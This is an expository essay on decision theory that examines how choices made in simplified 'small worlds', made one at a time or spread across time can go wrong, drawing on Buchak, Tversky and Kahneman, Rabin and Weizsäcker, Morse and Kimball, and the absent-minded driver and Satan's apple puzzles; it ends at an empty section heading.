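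His solution keeps Jeffrey's formula but replaces prob(Eᵢ | A) with prob_A(Eᵢ), the probability of Eᵢ on the supposition that the agent performs A. This supposition changes only what A would affect. Supposing that the traveller books B raises the probability of catching the train but doesn't change the probability of losing the luggage. Since prob_A is an ordinary probability measure, averaging in two steps still gives the same answer as averaging in one. But the agent now needs beliefs about causes, which Joyce thinks nobody can reduce to conditional probabilities.

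Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, instead keeps Lewis's theory and interprets the dependency hypotheses using causal models. These models represent which variables influence which, and an act is an intervention that sets one variable from outside. A model of the trip might contain only carefulness, the flight, the train and the luggage. Intervening on the flight cuts its link with carefulness, so the flight's correlation with lost luggage no longer matters. This approach suits small worlds well because a causal model can have very few variables. It still goes wrong if the agent leaves out a variable through which its choice makes a difference, such as the airline, when one airline loses more bags than the other.

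### Attitudes to risk that need the whole picture

Partition invariance depends on averaging, and some theories of rational choice do not simply average. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* for people who care especially about how badly things could turn out. It starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome, then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility, but if r(p) = p², uncertain gains count for less.

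Let x be a gamble that pays 0 or 200 units of utility with equal chances. With r(p) = p², it is worth 0 + (1/2)² × 200 = 50. Now suppose the agent can have either a sure 45 or an even chance of x or 50. If it treats x as an outcome worth 50, the uncertain option seems to yield 50 in any case, and the agent prefers it to 45. Described in full, that option pays 0, 50 or 200 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The agent has a 3/4 chance of getting at least 50 and a 1/4 chance of getting 200, so the option is worth

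0 + (3/4)² × 50 + (1/4)² × 150 = 28.125 + 9.375 = 37.5

The sure 45 is now better. The choice has reversed even though no probability or utility has changed, because the coarse description did not show a 1/4 chance of getting nothing. Someone who maximises ordinary expected utility would value the option at 75 under either description.

More detail can also make an option look better. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, consider a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2, which is worth 5/9 under the same weighting. Replacing the two lower outcomes with a single outcome worth 1/4, their own risk-weighted value, reduces the total to 4/9. Merging outcomes of equal utility does not change the total, and Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, routinely merges them before applying the weights.

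Buchak therefore intends her theory only for final outcomes, whose value depends on nothing further. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this restriction undermines her main reason for proposing the theory, a set of choices known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer option A below to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Expected utility theory cannot allow both preferences, but Buchak's theory can, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. But $1 million is not a final outcome, since the winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each sum with a bell curve of possible lives centered on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

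| Option | Value if money is a final outcome | Value if money leads to an uncertain life |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 1% nothing, 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C: 90% nothing, 10% $5 million | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D: 89% nothing, 11% $1 million | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

B is now better than A, because A no longer offers any certainty. Thoma and Weisberg tried other powers of p and found none that restored the usual preferences at this standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.1 restores them for powers between 2.05 and about 2.9, but then people would have to be almost completely certain that the million will leave them better off than they had expected to be without it. Thoma and Weisberg consider even p² extreme, since someone with this weighting would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

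Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, objects to the bell curves. A million dollars mostly protects people from the worst outcomes, so its curve should have a long tail only on the low side, while the curve for winning nothing should have a long tail on the high side. With curves like these and a smaller gap between the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, her theory yields the usual preferences under less extreme assumptions. She also argues that people take the thought experiment at face value and treat the money as good in itself. Their typical reason for choosing A is that it risks nothing, which supports this argument.

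This may let the theory account for those preferences, but it does not help an agent that has to work on part of a problem. Buchak agrees that a gamble within a larger gamble has no fixed value, because its contribution depends on the rest. For an agent with these attitudes, a subtask that leaves the outcome uncertain therefore has no single continuation value. Thoma and Weisberg suggest that people with limited powers of calculation should use ordinary expected utility for small problems. They note that on plausible assumptions, which Buchak discusses in her book, expected utility and the risk-weighted theory lead to nearly the same choices once everything is taken into account. That is reasonable advice for a minor choice among many other risks, but it would fail in the example of the sure 45 if nothing else were at stake, because expected utility favours the gamble that the full risk-weighted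 calculation rejects.

### Contingencies that the agent has not thought of

In all these cases the agent could have added the missing details with more effort. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) ask when a small world is adequate for someone who is altogether unaware of some contingencies. They describe the world as a list of yes-or-no propositions. Nature settles some of these, such as whether a force five hurricane strikes Galveston, and the decision-maker settles others, such as whether she insures her house in Houston against floods. She is aware of only some propositions of each kind.

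Let u₁ be the utility of the consequences she considers and u₂ the utility of those she does not. Her best choice in the small world is also part of the best overall plan if two conditions hold. The events she considers must be statistically independent of those she does not, and her total utility must have the form

u = u₁ + u₂ + k u₁u₂

where k is a constant and both 1 + k u₁ and 1 + k u₂ are always positive. If k is zero, total utility is just a sum, and she can maximise u₁ by itself even without independence. Otherwise the formula is equivalent to

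1 + k u = (1 + k u₁)(1 + k u₂)

Because the two factors are independent, she can take the expected value of each separately. The second factor is always positive, so what she has overlooked can change the size of the differences between her options but not their order.

Money satisfies the condition on utility if her willingness to accept a given bet does not depend on how rich she is, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. Overlooked gains and losses then do not affect her choice as long as they are independent of the events she is considering. But suppose she is considering buying shares in a roofing company and has never thought about hurricanes. A hurricane would damage her house and bring the company business, so the shares would partly insure her, and she will undervalue them because she overlooks this.

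She cannot check the conditions when she decides, because they concern propositions she has never considered. Someone with a wider view can check them, and so can she later. Grant and Quiggin show that if suitable versions of the conditions hold at every stage as her awareness grows, she will still judge each earlier decision to have been the best, given the information she had then.

The conditions often fail, and an agent that becomes aware of something new has to revise its estimates. In *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, Dietrich (2018) derives three rules for this from axioms that generalise Savage's. The probabilities of events the agent already recognised all change in the same proportion. The utilities of outcomes it already recognised may change only by a shift and a positive rescaling, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Finally, enough probabilities never change,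 and Dietrich interprets these as objective risks.

His example is a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island who has not thought of tsunamis. Suppose the planner gives calm conditions a probability of 0.9 and an earthquake 0.1. After hearing about tsunamis, the planner gives them a probability of 0.05. The other two probabilities fall to 0.855 and 0.095, so calm is still nine times as likely as an earthquake. But the best site may change. If a coastal site is worth 10 without a tsunami and −100 with one, its expected utility drops from 10 to 4.5, making it worse than an inland site worth 8 in any case.

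Under the rules, the planner decides how likely a tsunami is. The rules also assume the discovery reveals nothing about the older possibilities. If hearing about tsunamis made him realise he had underestimated the danger of earthquakes too, he would have good reason to change the ratio of nine to one.

### Choosing and revising the frame

Shafer sees an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison is more convincing for a lottery ticket than for Jones's convertible. Treating the analysis as an analogy explains how a small world can be useful even if nobody could describe the grand world behind it. But the agent has no general test of when to trust the analogy, and if two small worlds lead to opposite choices, it has to judge which comparison is closer.

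Binmore would restrict Bayesian decision theory to small worlds. He compares it to Euclid's geometry, which is accurate for a small triangle drawn on the ground but not for one that covers much of the earth. In a small world as he understands it, people can think through every piece of information they might receive. They consider what they would believe after each possible course of events and adjust these beliefs until they are consistent, before working back to the probabilities they should start with. Outside such a world, an event like the credit crunch of 2007–2008 may make people rethink everything, and they may reasonably reverse their view of which of two older possibilities is more likely. Dietrich's first rule forbids such a reversal. The rule seems right for a discovery that merely adds a possibility, but when a discovery exposes a flaw in the agent's earlier thinking, Binmore's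 position seems right.

Under a strict reading of Binmore's restriction, the theory would apply to very few decisions, since Savage thought that even a picnic was too complicated to plan completely. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, takes a more permissive view. He divides decision-making into two stages, in which an agent first settles on a small world and then analyses it, and he argues that existing theories cover only the second. To show how hard the first stage is, he quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon, but the bomb is on it too. A second robot is designed to consider every implication of its plan, and the bomb explodes while it is still working out how many times the wheels will turn. A third is designed to ignore irrelevant implications, and the bomb explodes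 while it is listing them.

An agent might try to protect itself by reserving, say, 1% of its probability for "something else". Greco objects that the agent would have no basis for estimating what its acts would achieve in that case. He would rather the agent use a simple model and be ready to switch to another, though he admits that nobody has a good account of when to replace it.

Laskey and Lehner (1994), in *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds*, treat building and revising such models as a decision problem. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies one such decision, in which an agent can split an act into more specific ones but does not know in advance what distinctions it will find. Suppose the agent values going out at 5 and staying at home at 6. If it expects a closer look to reveal one way of going out worth 3 and another worth 7, looking would raise the value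 of its best option from 6 to 7. Looking is therefore worthwhile if the effort lowers that value by less than 1.

This approach could lead to an infinite regress. To estimate the effect of a closer look, the agent needs another small world, which might also need refining. At some point the agent has to follow a rule or a habit without calculating whether doing so is worthwhile.

Laskey (1992), in *Bayesian Meta-Reasoning*, offers a rule that could serve this purpose. The agent tracks how well its model performs over repeated problems and rejects the model if the results are too unlikely under it, without first having to specify an alternative. The components of the test can then guide the search for a better model. Suppose an agent has taken a probability of 1/4 from a pseudo-microcosm when the true probability is 1/2. In 100 trials it would expect the event about 25 times but see it about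 50 times, which is nearly six standard deviations too many. The agent has no such record for a decision that arises only once. A test of predictions alone would also miss the picnicker's mistake, which was only about the racket's value.

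## Separate decisions that combine badly

An agent can describe each of its decisions accurately and still do badly by making them one at a time. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. After reading both problems, 84% of the students took the sure gain, 87% gambled on the loss, and 73% did both.

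Since the results add up, these students had in effect chosen the top row of this table over the bottom one:

| Combination | With a 25% chance | With a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | Gain $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 |

The bottom row is $10 better in each column. Economists call the popular pair *dominated* because anyone who prefers more money to less should reject it. Only 3% of the students chose the better pair, but when Tversky and Kahneman showed another group the two combinations already added up, all 86 members chose it. The error persisted when real money was at stake. In a group of 126, 60% chose the dominated pair when the amounts were one-fiftieth the size and one person in ten played for cash.

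Each choice looks reasonable by itself. Taking the $240 gives up $10 of expected value for certainty, and the two options for losses have the same expected value. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, and that each further dollar matters less than the one before. For instance, if value grew with the square root of the amount, $240 would be worth 15.5 and a 25% chance of $1,000 only 7.9. A loss of $750 would count as −27.4, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 as −23.7. Someone with these values would take the sure $240 in the first problem and gamble to avoid the sure loss in the second.

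### Narrow bracketing

*Narrow bracketing* means judging each decision separately when only the combined result matters. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009), the economists Rabin and Weizsäcker tested for it in 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They used Tversky and Kahneman's problem but changed the currency to pounds and divided the amounts by 100. The day before, they emailed each person a promise of £22 for attending, so that people would already think of the money as theirs and experience losing any of it as a loss. Each person saw one of four versions of the problem.

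| Version | People | Chose the dominated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Small amounts, real money | 53 | 28% |
| Small amounts, hypothetical | 44 | 34% |
| Amounts 100 times larger, hypothetical | 48 | 54% |
| Small amounts, real money, combinations already added up | 45 | 0% |

The gap between 28% and 34% could easily be due to chance, so paying people made no clear difference. Showing them the totals eliminated the error.

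Rabin and Weizsäcker also put hypothetical questions to a representative sample of Americans. On the original problem, 66% chose the dominated pair, compared with 6% of those who saw the totals. In a new problem, people chose between a sure $1,500 and a coin toss for $1,000 or $2,100, and between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing nothing. 67% gambled on the loss, even though no combination could leave them poorer than before and people usually avoid risk when they can only gain. Half combined that gamble with the sure $1,500, a pair worth $50 less on average than the reverse pair. Another problem is harder to interpret, because 29% made the dominated choice even after seeing the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation for that.

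Using a statistical model, they attributed 89% of the survey decisions to narrow bracketing, but the model relied on the strong assumption that everyone had the same preferences. They also compared two groups that saw the same options bracketed differently, which didn't require that assumption. In that comparison, people who looked at the totals could account for at most 33% of the choices. Neither education nor mathematical skill made a significant difference, which suggests that people don't add up the results because it doesn't occur to them, rather than because they find the sum too hard.

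### Which preferences make separate choice safe

The loss gamble is the gain gamble with $1,000 subtracted from both outcomes. People who chose the dominated pair therefore gave up $10 in expected value to avoid a risk, then took on the same risk with no increase in expected value. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that almost anyone who brackets narrowly will choose a dominated combination in some set of choices, even if they never seek out risk.

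Their proof uses the *risk premium*, the expected value that a person would give up to avoid a gamble. Suppose someone considers a coin toss for $0 or $100 as good as a sure $40, a premium of $10. With $1,000 added to both outcomes, the risk bothers them less, and they consider the toss as good as a sure $1,048, a premium of $2. They will take $41 over the smaller toss, and they will take the larger toss over $1,047. That leaves them with either $1,041 or $1,141. The opposite choices would have left them with either $1,047 or $1,147.

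The trap works whenever the premium changes as the gamble shifts up or down. It never works on people with constant absolute risk aversion, whose premium for a gamble stays the same however rich they are. Such people's expected utility from independent gambles splits into separate factors, as in Grant and Quiggin's analysis, so they can make each choice without considering the other.

Suppose one bet wins $110 if a coin lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails, and a second bet on the same toss has the opposite payoffs. A cautious person may refuse each bet, although taking both guarantees a $10 gain. When gambles can be correlated, only someone who is indifferent to risk can safely bracket narrowly, meaning judge each gamble on its own.

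Paying some attention to the total does not remove the danger either. Rabin and Weizsäcker showed that if a person whose risk aversion is not constant gives even slight weight to the separate results, some pair of decisions will lead them to a dominated choice. They did not investigate how often such pairs come up outside the laboratory. With sums like those in the survey, a pair designed to exploit the preferences they estimated could cost a person about $183. Ordinary losses may be much smaller.

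### Separability

These results are instances of a more general condition. Let x be the choice in one part of a problem and y the choices everywhere else. The part is *separable* if, for all x, x′, y and y′,

(x, y) is at least as good as (x′, y) exactly when (x, y′) is at least as good as (x′, y′)

Savage's postulate P2 is a requirement of this kind, with events in place of parts. If a utility function U represents the agent's preferences, separability allows us to write it as

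U(x, y) = F(v(x), y)

where F increases with v. The function v is then a local criterion that ranks the options in x correctly whatever happens in y.

One decision may be separable from a second decision that still depends on it. Suppose a cook rates steak with wine at 3, steak with beer at 2, sausages with beer at 1 and sausages with wine at 0. Steak is better than sausages with either drink, so the cook can choose the food without thinking about the drink, but the better drink depends on the food, since the cook prefers wine with steak and beer with sausages.

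The ranking of two options sometimes depends on what else a person has. A sure $240 is better than a sure $200 whatever else the person receives, but the ranking of a sure $240 against a gamble may reverse when the rest of the person's money changes. Separate decisions can therefore combine badly even when their results simply add up.

### Splitting a household budget

McKean's shopper, who divides an income among food, clothing and housing before choosing any shoes, needs preferences that allow this. In 1957 the economist Robert Strotz described such preferences as a *utility tree*. Each category has a utility of its own, and total utility depends on the purchases only through these:

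U = F(v_food, v_clothing, v_housing)

Once the household has decided how much to spend on food, it can choose the best food this money will buy and ignore everything else. Deciding how much to spend is harder. To divide its income perfectly, the household has to know how much v_food it could get from each possible food budget at current prices, and likewise for the other categories. To find this out, it would have to solve the food problem for every budget it might choose.

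Strotz thought that one price index per category would be enough. Two years later W. M. Gorman showed that this shortcut needs stronger conditions. It works if the household buys the items in each category in the same proportions however much it spends on that category. It also works in some cases where total utility is the sum of the category utilities and these have a special mathematical form.

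A household that uses a single index of food prices to decide how much to spend on food may choose the wrong amount. For example, a household might spend the first $40 of its food budget on bread and the rest on meat. If meat doubles in price, a $40 budget buys what it did before, while a $100 budget buys only half as much meat, so no single index fits both budgets.

Categories can also distort a choice that follows a loss. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine losing a $10 bill on the way into a theatre, 88% said they would still pay $10 for a ticket. Of another group, asked to imagine losing a ticket that had cost $10, only 46% said they would buy a new one. Both groups are $10 poorer and can see the play for another $10. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people charge both tickets to a mental account for the play, which then seems to cost $20, but do not charge the lost bill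 to that account.

### A shared resource and its price

A limited resource can link two parts of a problem even if the total gain is the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a firm's design and testing departments share a machine that runs for five hours a day, and each department gains less from each extra hour than from the one before.

| Value of each extra hour | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
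|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | $90 | $70 | $50 | $30 | $10 |
| Testing | $60 | $40 | $20 | $5 | $0 |

If the machine is free to use and design gets to it first, design will take all five hours and the firm will gain $250. Design's fifth hour brings in $10, but testing could have used that hour to bring in $60. The best plan gives three hours to design and two to testing, for a total of $310.

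Suppose the firm charges the departments $35 an hour. Design will want only the three hours it values at more than that, and testing will want two, so together they fill the machine's five hours even though neither department knows the other's figures. At $15 they would ask for seven hours, and at $55 they would use three and leave the machine idle for two. The firm can therefore look for the right price by raising it when the departments ask for too much time and lowering it when the machine is idle. At the right price, the charge for an hour is at least what that hour would have been worth to the other department.

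In *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization*, Marshall (1953) proved a simple case of the theorem behind a "Golden Rule" that Hitch had discussed for allocating scarce resources. For a more general case, he referred readers to economist Kenneth Arrow's work on when prices lead separate decision-makers to an efficient result. Such results usually require that each extra unit of a resource add no more than the one before.

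All-or-nothing jobs don't meet this requirement, so there may be no right price for them. Suppose the machine has five hours available and the firm has three possible jobs. One takes three hours and earns $90, another takes three hours and earns $84, and the third takes two hours and earns $50. The firm does best to run the $90 job and the $50 job. But the $50 job is worth running only if machine time is priced at $25 an hour or less, and at that price the $84 job, which earns $28 an hour, is worth running too. Since no hourly price selects the best pair, someone has to compare the jobs directly.

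A price can also leave out costs that fall on other people. McKean, following Hitch, compared a department that ignores its effects on other departments to a factory that burns soft coal and adds to its neighbours' laundry bills. The factory's accounts leave out those bills, even if they are otherwise accurate.

### Guns, nets and aircraft

During the Second World War, military analysts often had to choose a measure of success for one small part of the war effort. Morse and Kimball drew on their work for the US Navy to describe several such choices in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951). Early in the war, air attacks were seriously damaging many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and some of the ships received antiaircraft guns and crews. The guns were expensive, and other units needed them too. The crews had little training and shot down the attacking plane in only about 4%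 of attacks. By that measure the guns seemed not worth installing, and the argument over them went on for nearly a year.

But the guns were there to protect the ships. Analysts compared ships that fired on their attackers with ships that had no gun or did not use it. Gunfire made low-level bombing considerably less accurate and had a similar effect on dive-bombing. Morse and Kimball concluded that the guns were worth more than they cost because they cut a ship's chance of sinking by more than half.

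This comparison was not an experiment, so it may somewhat overstate how much the guns helped. Some crews may have failed to fire because the attack surprised them, and their ships might have been easier to hit anyway. Still, the number of planes shot down was clearly the wrong measure, since a gunner who spoils a bomber's aim has protected the ship even if the plane gets home.

Antitorpedo nets did well by a local measure but were a poor investment. The nets, which hung from booms at the ship's side, covered about three-quarters of the ship and could stop 85% of the Germans' electric torpedoes and 20% of their air-driven ones. Given the mix of torpedoes that submarines carried, nets should have stopped about 44% of hits. About 600 ships received them. A later review found that submarines had torpedoed ten ships that had their nets in use, and that the nets had saved the equivalent of between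 three and four ships with their cargoes. Fitting the nets had cost about twice as much as the ships and cargoes they saved were worth, not counting maintenance. The review recommended fitting no more.

Aircraft could help against submarines in several ways, each with its own immediate results. To compare them, Morse and Kimball converted the results for the second half of 1942 into merchant ships saved.

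| Use of 100 flights | Immediate result | Ships saved |
|---|---|---|
| Escorting threatened convoys | Protection during likely attacks | About 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | Half a submarine sunk, and about one submarine-month of delay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys | Protection that is needed about a tenth of the time | About 3 |
| Bombing submarine bases | About 1.4 submarine-months lost to slower repairs | About 1 |

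The Germans had lost about 15 submarine-months to some 1,100 bombing flights against their submarine bases. A submarine on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids had saved about 12 ships. Morse and Kimball advised that a commander with very few planes should use them to protect threatened convoys, and that one with more should probably send some to the Bay of Biscay.

Counting ships saved per flight still assumes that every flight takes a plane away from equally valuable work. Morse and Kimball noted that commanders could occasionally divert bombers from other missions to attack the bases, but could not use the same bombers to escort convoys. A flight, like an hour on the shared machine, has to be weighed against what else the plane could have done. The same is true of the guns, since a gun that protects a merchant ship well might have done more good somewhere else.

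### Hitch and the choice of criteria

Hitch complained in 1953 that operations researchers usually adopted the first plausible measure that came to mind, or tried several and compromised among the results. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* he agreed that the most common fallacies in the field concerned the choice of criteria. He proposed making each lower-level criterion consistent with the aims of the levels above it, a remedy that McKean elaborated.

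McKean's examples of criteria that fail this test include the number of licences a government office grants per dollar and the number of letters it writes per typist. Maximising ratios like these can lead an office to do too little. An office that spends $1 to achieve a gain worth $5 has a better ratio than one that spends $10 to achieve a gain worth $20, but its net gain is $4 instead of $10. McKean therefore preferred to maximise gains minus costs, though he admitted that this leaves open what to count as a gain or a cost.

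Hitch and McKean did not expect organisations to give up sub-optimization. McKean wrote that "we have to live with" it, and *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures* (McKean, 1957) again described dividing problems into manageable parts as inevitable. Hitch hoped that economics could make it safer. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* quotes his remark that economic theory was the only discipline he knew of that had tried to explore how lower and higher levels of sub-optimization are related.

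He also came to think that analysts should examine the objectives they receive from above. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960) he argued that there is no essential difference between means and ends. Shooting down planes, for example, is a means of saving ships, and saving ships is a means of winning the war. He added that an analyst may often be unable to help at a low level without also helping at a high one.

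This is good advice for analysts with access to the higher levels, but many do not have it. Morse and Kimball considered whether aircraft should bomb the enemy's factories or sink his ships, and suggested comparing the months of labour he would need to replace the losses from each. They warned that such broad comparisons are usually futile unless the analyst works at a high level of command, because the records of a single service often lack some of the necessary data.

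## Steps that are each optimal in a plan that is not

The parts of a problem can also be one agent's choices at different times. Often the agent can safely check its plan one step at a time. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes the result that justifies this for an agent with *perfect recall*, which never forgets what it has seen or done. In a finite problem, if such an agent cannot gain at any point by changing only its choice there, its whole plan is optimal. This assumes that the agent will carry out the rest of the plan. In the three thought experiments below, the agent forgets, faces infinitely many choices, or fails to carry out its plan.

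### The absent-minded driver

In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He also cannot leave himself a note, so his plan has to treat both exits alike.

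If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3, and it is worth 4/3.

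Now he reaches an exit. Over many trips with this plan, he would come to the first exit every time and to the second on two trips out of three. Three-fifths of his arrivals would be at the first exit, so he gives probability 3/5 to being there now. Suppose he reconsiders p and assumes that his new choice will also apply at the next exit, if there is one ahead. At the first exit a new p is worth V(p), and at the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. His expected value is

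3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

His expected payoff, calculated at an exit, is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he stays at 2/3. His preferences have not changed, and he always knew that he would reach an exit, yet he now wants to change his plan. If he continued with probability 1/3 at both exits, the expected payoff of the whole trip would be only V(1/3) = 1.

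The conflict comes from the premise that his new choice affects what he does at the exit ahead but not at the one he may have passed. The 3/5 probability of being at the first exit assumes that he followed the old plan there. If he had already switched to 1/3, he would reach the second exit less often, and the probability of being at the first would be 3/4. With that belief the best p is 1/2, which changes the belief again. The adjustments converge to p = 4/9, the only value that this reasoning would not change. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, still less than the original plan's.

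Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view a driver at one exit decides only what to do there, and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Holding the other choice at 2/3 produces these values:

| Choice now | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
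| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had made the same calculation in their original paper and proved that an optimal plan always passes this kind of test.

But indifference gives him no reason to follow the plan either. Exiting for certain looks just as good to him, and if he did that at both exits he would get 0. His reason for choosing 2/3 has to be that it was the plan.

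The reply also works only if the driver can randomise. If he can't, his best plan is to continue at both exits, and he will consider each exit equally likely when he reaches one. If he assumes he will continue at the other exit, he expects 2 from exiting and 1 from continuing, so he wants to exit. If his plan were to exit, he would know that he was at the first exit and would want to continue. Wei Dai, in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, points out that no choice in this version passes the test of Aumann and colleagues, even though a best plan exists.

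The driver's beliefs are also disputed. He could count trips instead of arrivals, dividing the probability of each trip equally among the exits it passes. This gives probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, which makes continuing worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he would again depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of counting reasonable, but showed that someone who counts trips can be led into losing bets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person will face one decision or two, and the person cannot tell these occasions apart. Someone who counts trips gives probability 1/2 to the one-decision case and accepts a bet that wins $1.10 in that case and loses $1 in the other. If the bet is offered at every decision, the person wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

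*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the method of counting arrivals to problems where something else, such as a predictor, depends on the agent's policy. If this dependence is smooth, the best advance plan is compatible with causal decision theory, given suitable beliefs about where the agent is. In some problems where the dependence is discontinuous, no reasonable beliefs make the two compatible.

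Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) remained unconvinced that a driver can control only his present action. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* describes a driver who follows a computer program and can replace it at any exit with another that will run from then on, so his choice carries over to the next exit. If he is the kind of driver who replaces the program, he will do it at the first exit and never face the question again. He should then be certain that he is at the first exit, where 2/3 is the best choice after all. But if he therefore keeps the program, he can no longer be certain where he is, and the argument starts again.

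Another way out, which Piccione and Rubinstein mention, is to stop maximising expected utility in such cases. In Savage's theory, states do not depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what he did at the first. Wei Dai suggests that the driver recall or recompute the best plan and carry it out, without estimating where he is. This is sound practical advice, and Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they had no firm view on how to resolve the conflict between the two ways of reasoning.

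### Satan's apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case that doesn't involve forgetting. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, taking piece 1 gives her more apple at no risk. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave the Garden anyway, and taking piece 1 still gives her more apple. Taking it is therefore better whatever she does with the rest. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

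Taking each piece ranks above refusing it whatever the other choices are, so each piece is separable in the sense defined earlier. The faulty premise is that a combination of such choices must be the best one available. This is true in finite cases, as Arntzenius and colleagues show with the example of choosing an outfit. Suppose someone's green trousers go better than any other pair with every possible choice of shoes, shirt and so on. If there are finitely many outfits, at least one is best, and it must include the green trousers because changing into them would improve any outfit that did not. This reasoning does not apply to Eve because she has no best combination, since she can improve on any finite number of pieces by taking one more.

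The puzzle disappears if the number of pieces is limited. If the apple has a thousand pieces and taking all of them is safe, she should take them all. If God expels anyone who takes more than a hundred, the 101st piece gets her expelled, so taking a piece is no longer better regardless of her other choices. Even if she doesn't know the limit, each piece might put her over it, and she should weigh that risk against the extra apple. The original puzzle needs a penalty that no single piece can trigger. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes this as a discontinuity at infinity, where the value of the final result is far below the value that the sequence of choices was approaching.

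If Eve can make all her choices together, she can avoid the trap by picking some large finite number of pieces. If she must make them one after another, perhaps faster and faster so that she finishes within an hour, whether she should take piece 1 depends on how that affects her later choices. If taking it would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse. Satan's argument works only if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on the others. In that case, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude, rationality requires her to take each piece and so lose the Garden.

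Arntzenius and colleagues make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Advisor 37 cares only about Eve and cannot affect what the others do, so he should advise taking piece 37. If he thinks the others reason as he does, advising her to refuse it would be evidence that they will do the same. But his advice would not cause theirs, just as there was no causal link between the traveller's booking and the lost luggage. Arntzenius and colleagues accept causal decision theory, so they do not count this evidence as a reason to refuse.

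Eve could escape if she could bind herself, for example by committing irrevocably to taking the first million pieces and no more. An ordinary intention would not be enough, because after the millionth piece she would have the same reason to take another as before. The commitment also has to be perfectly reliable. If she had even a one in ten million independent chance of taking each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

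Binding therefore solves Eve's practical problem, though it does not tell her which number to choose. It replaces her many small choices with one large one, so it does not justify making them separately. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an Eve who cannot bind herself is unfortunate but not irrational, because people face individual decisions and each of hers is right. They would not count her ruin against her decision rule. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

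The defence is persuasive for the advisors, since none of them can do anything about the others. It is weaker for someone who can choose a rule in advance, because that person has good reason to avoid a rule that leads to certain ruin. An agent that makes finitely many decisions will never face Eve's problem, but it may make a simpler mistake that Arntzenius and colleagues also describe. A man in Purgatory accepts a day in Hell in exchange for two later days in Heaven. He accepts the same offer every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell. He goes wrong by judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

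### Professor Procrastinate

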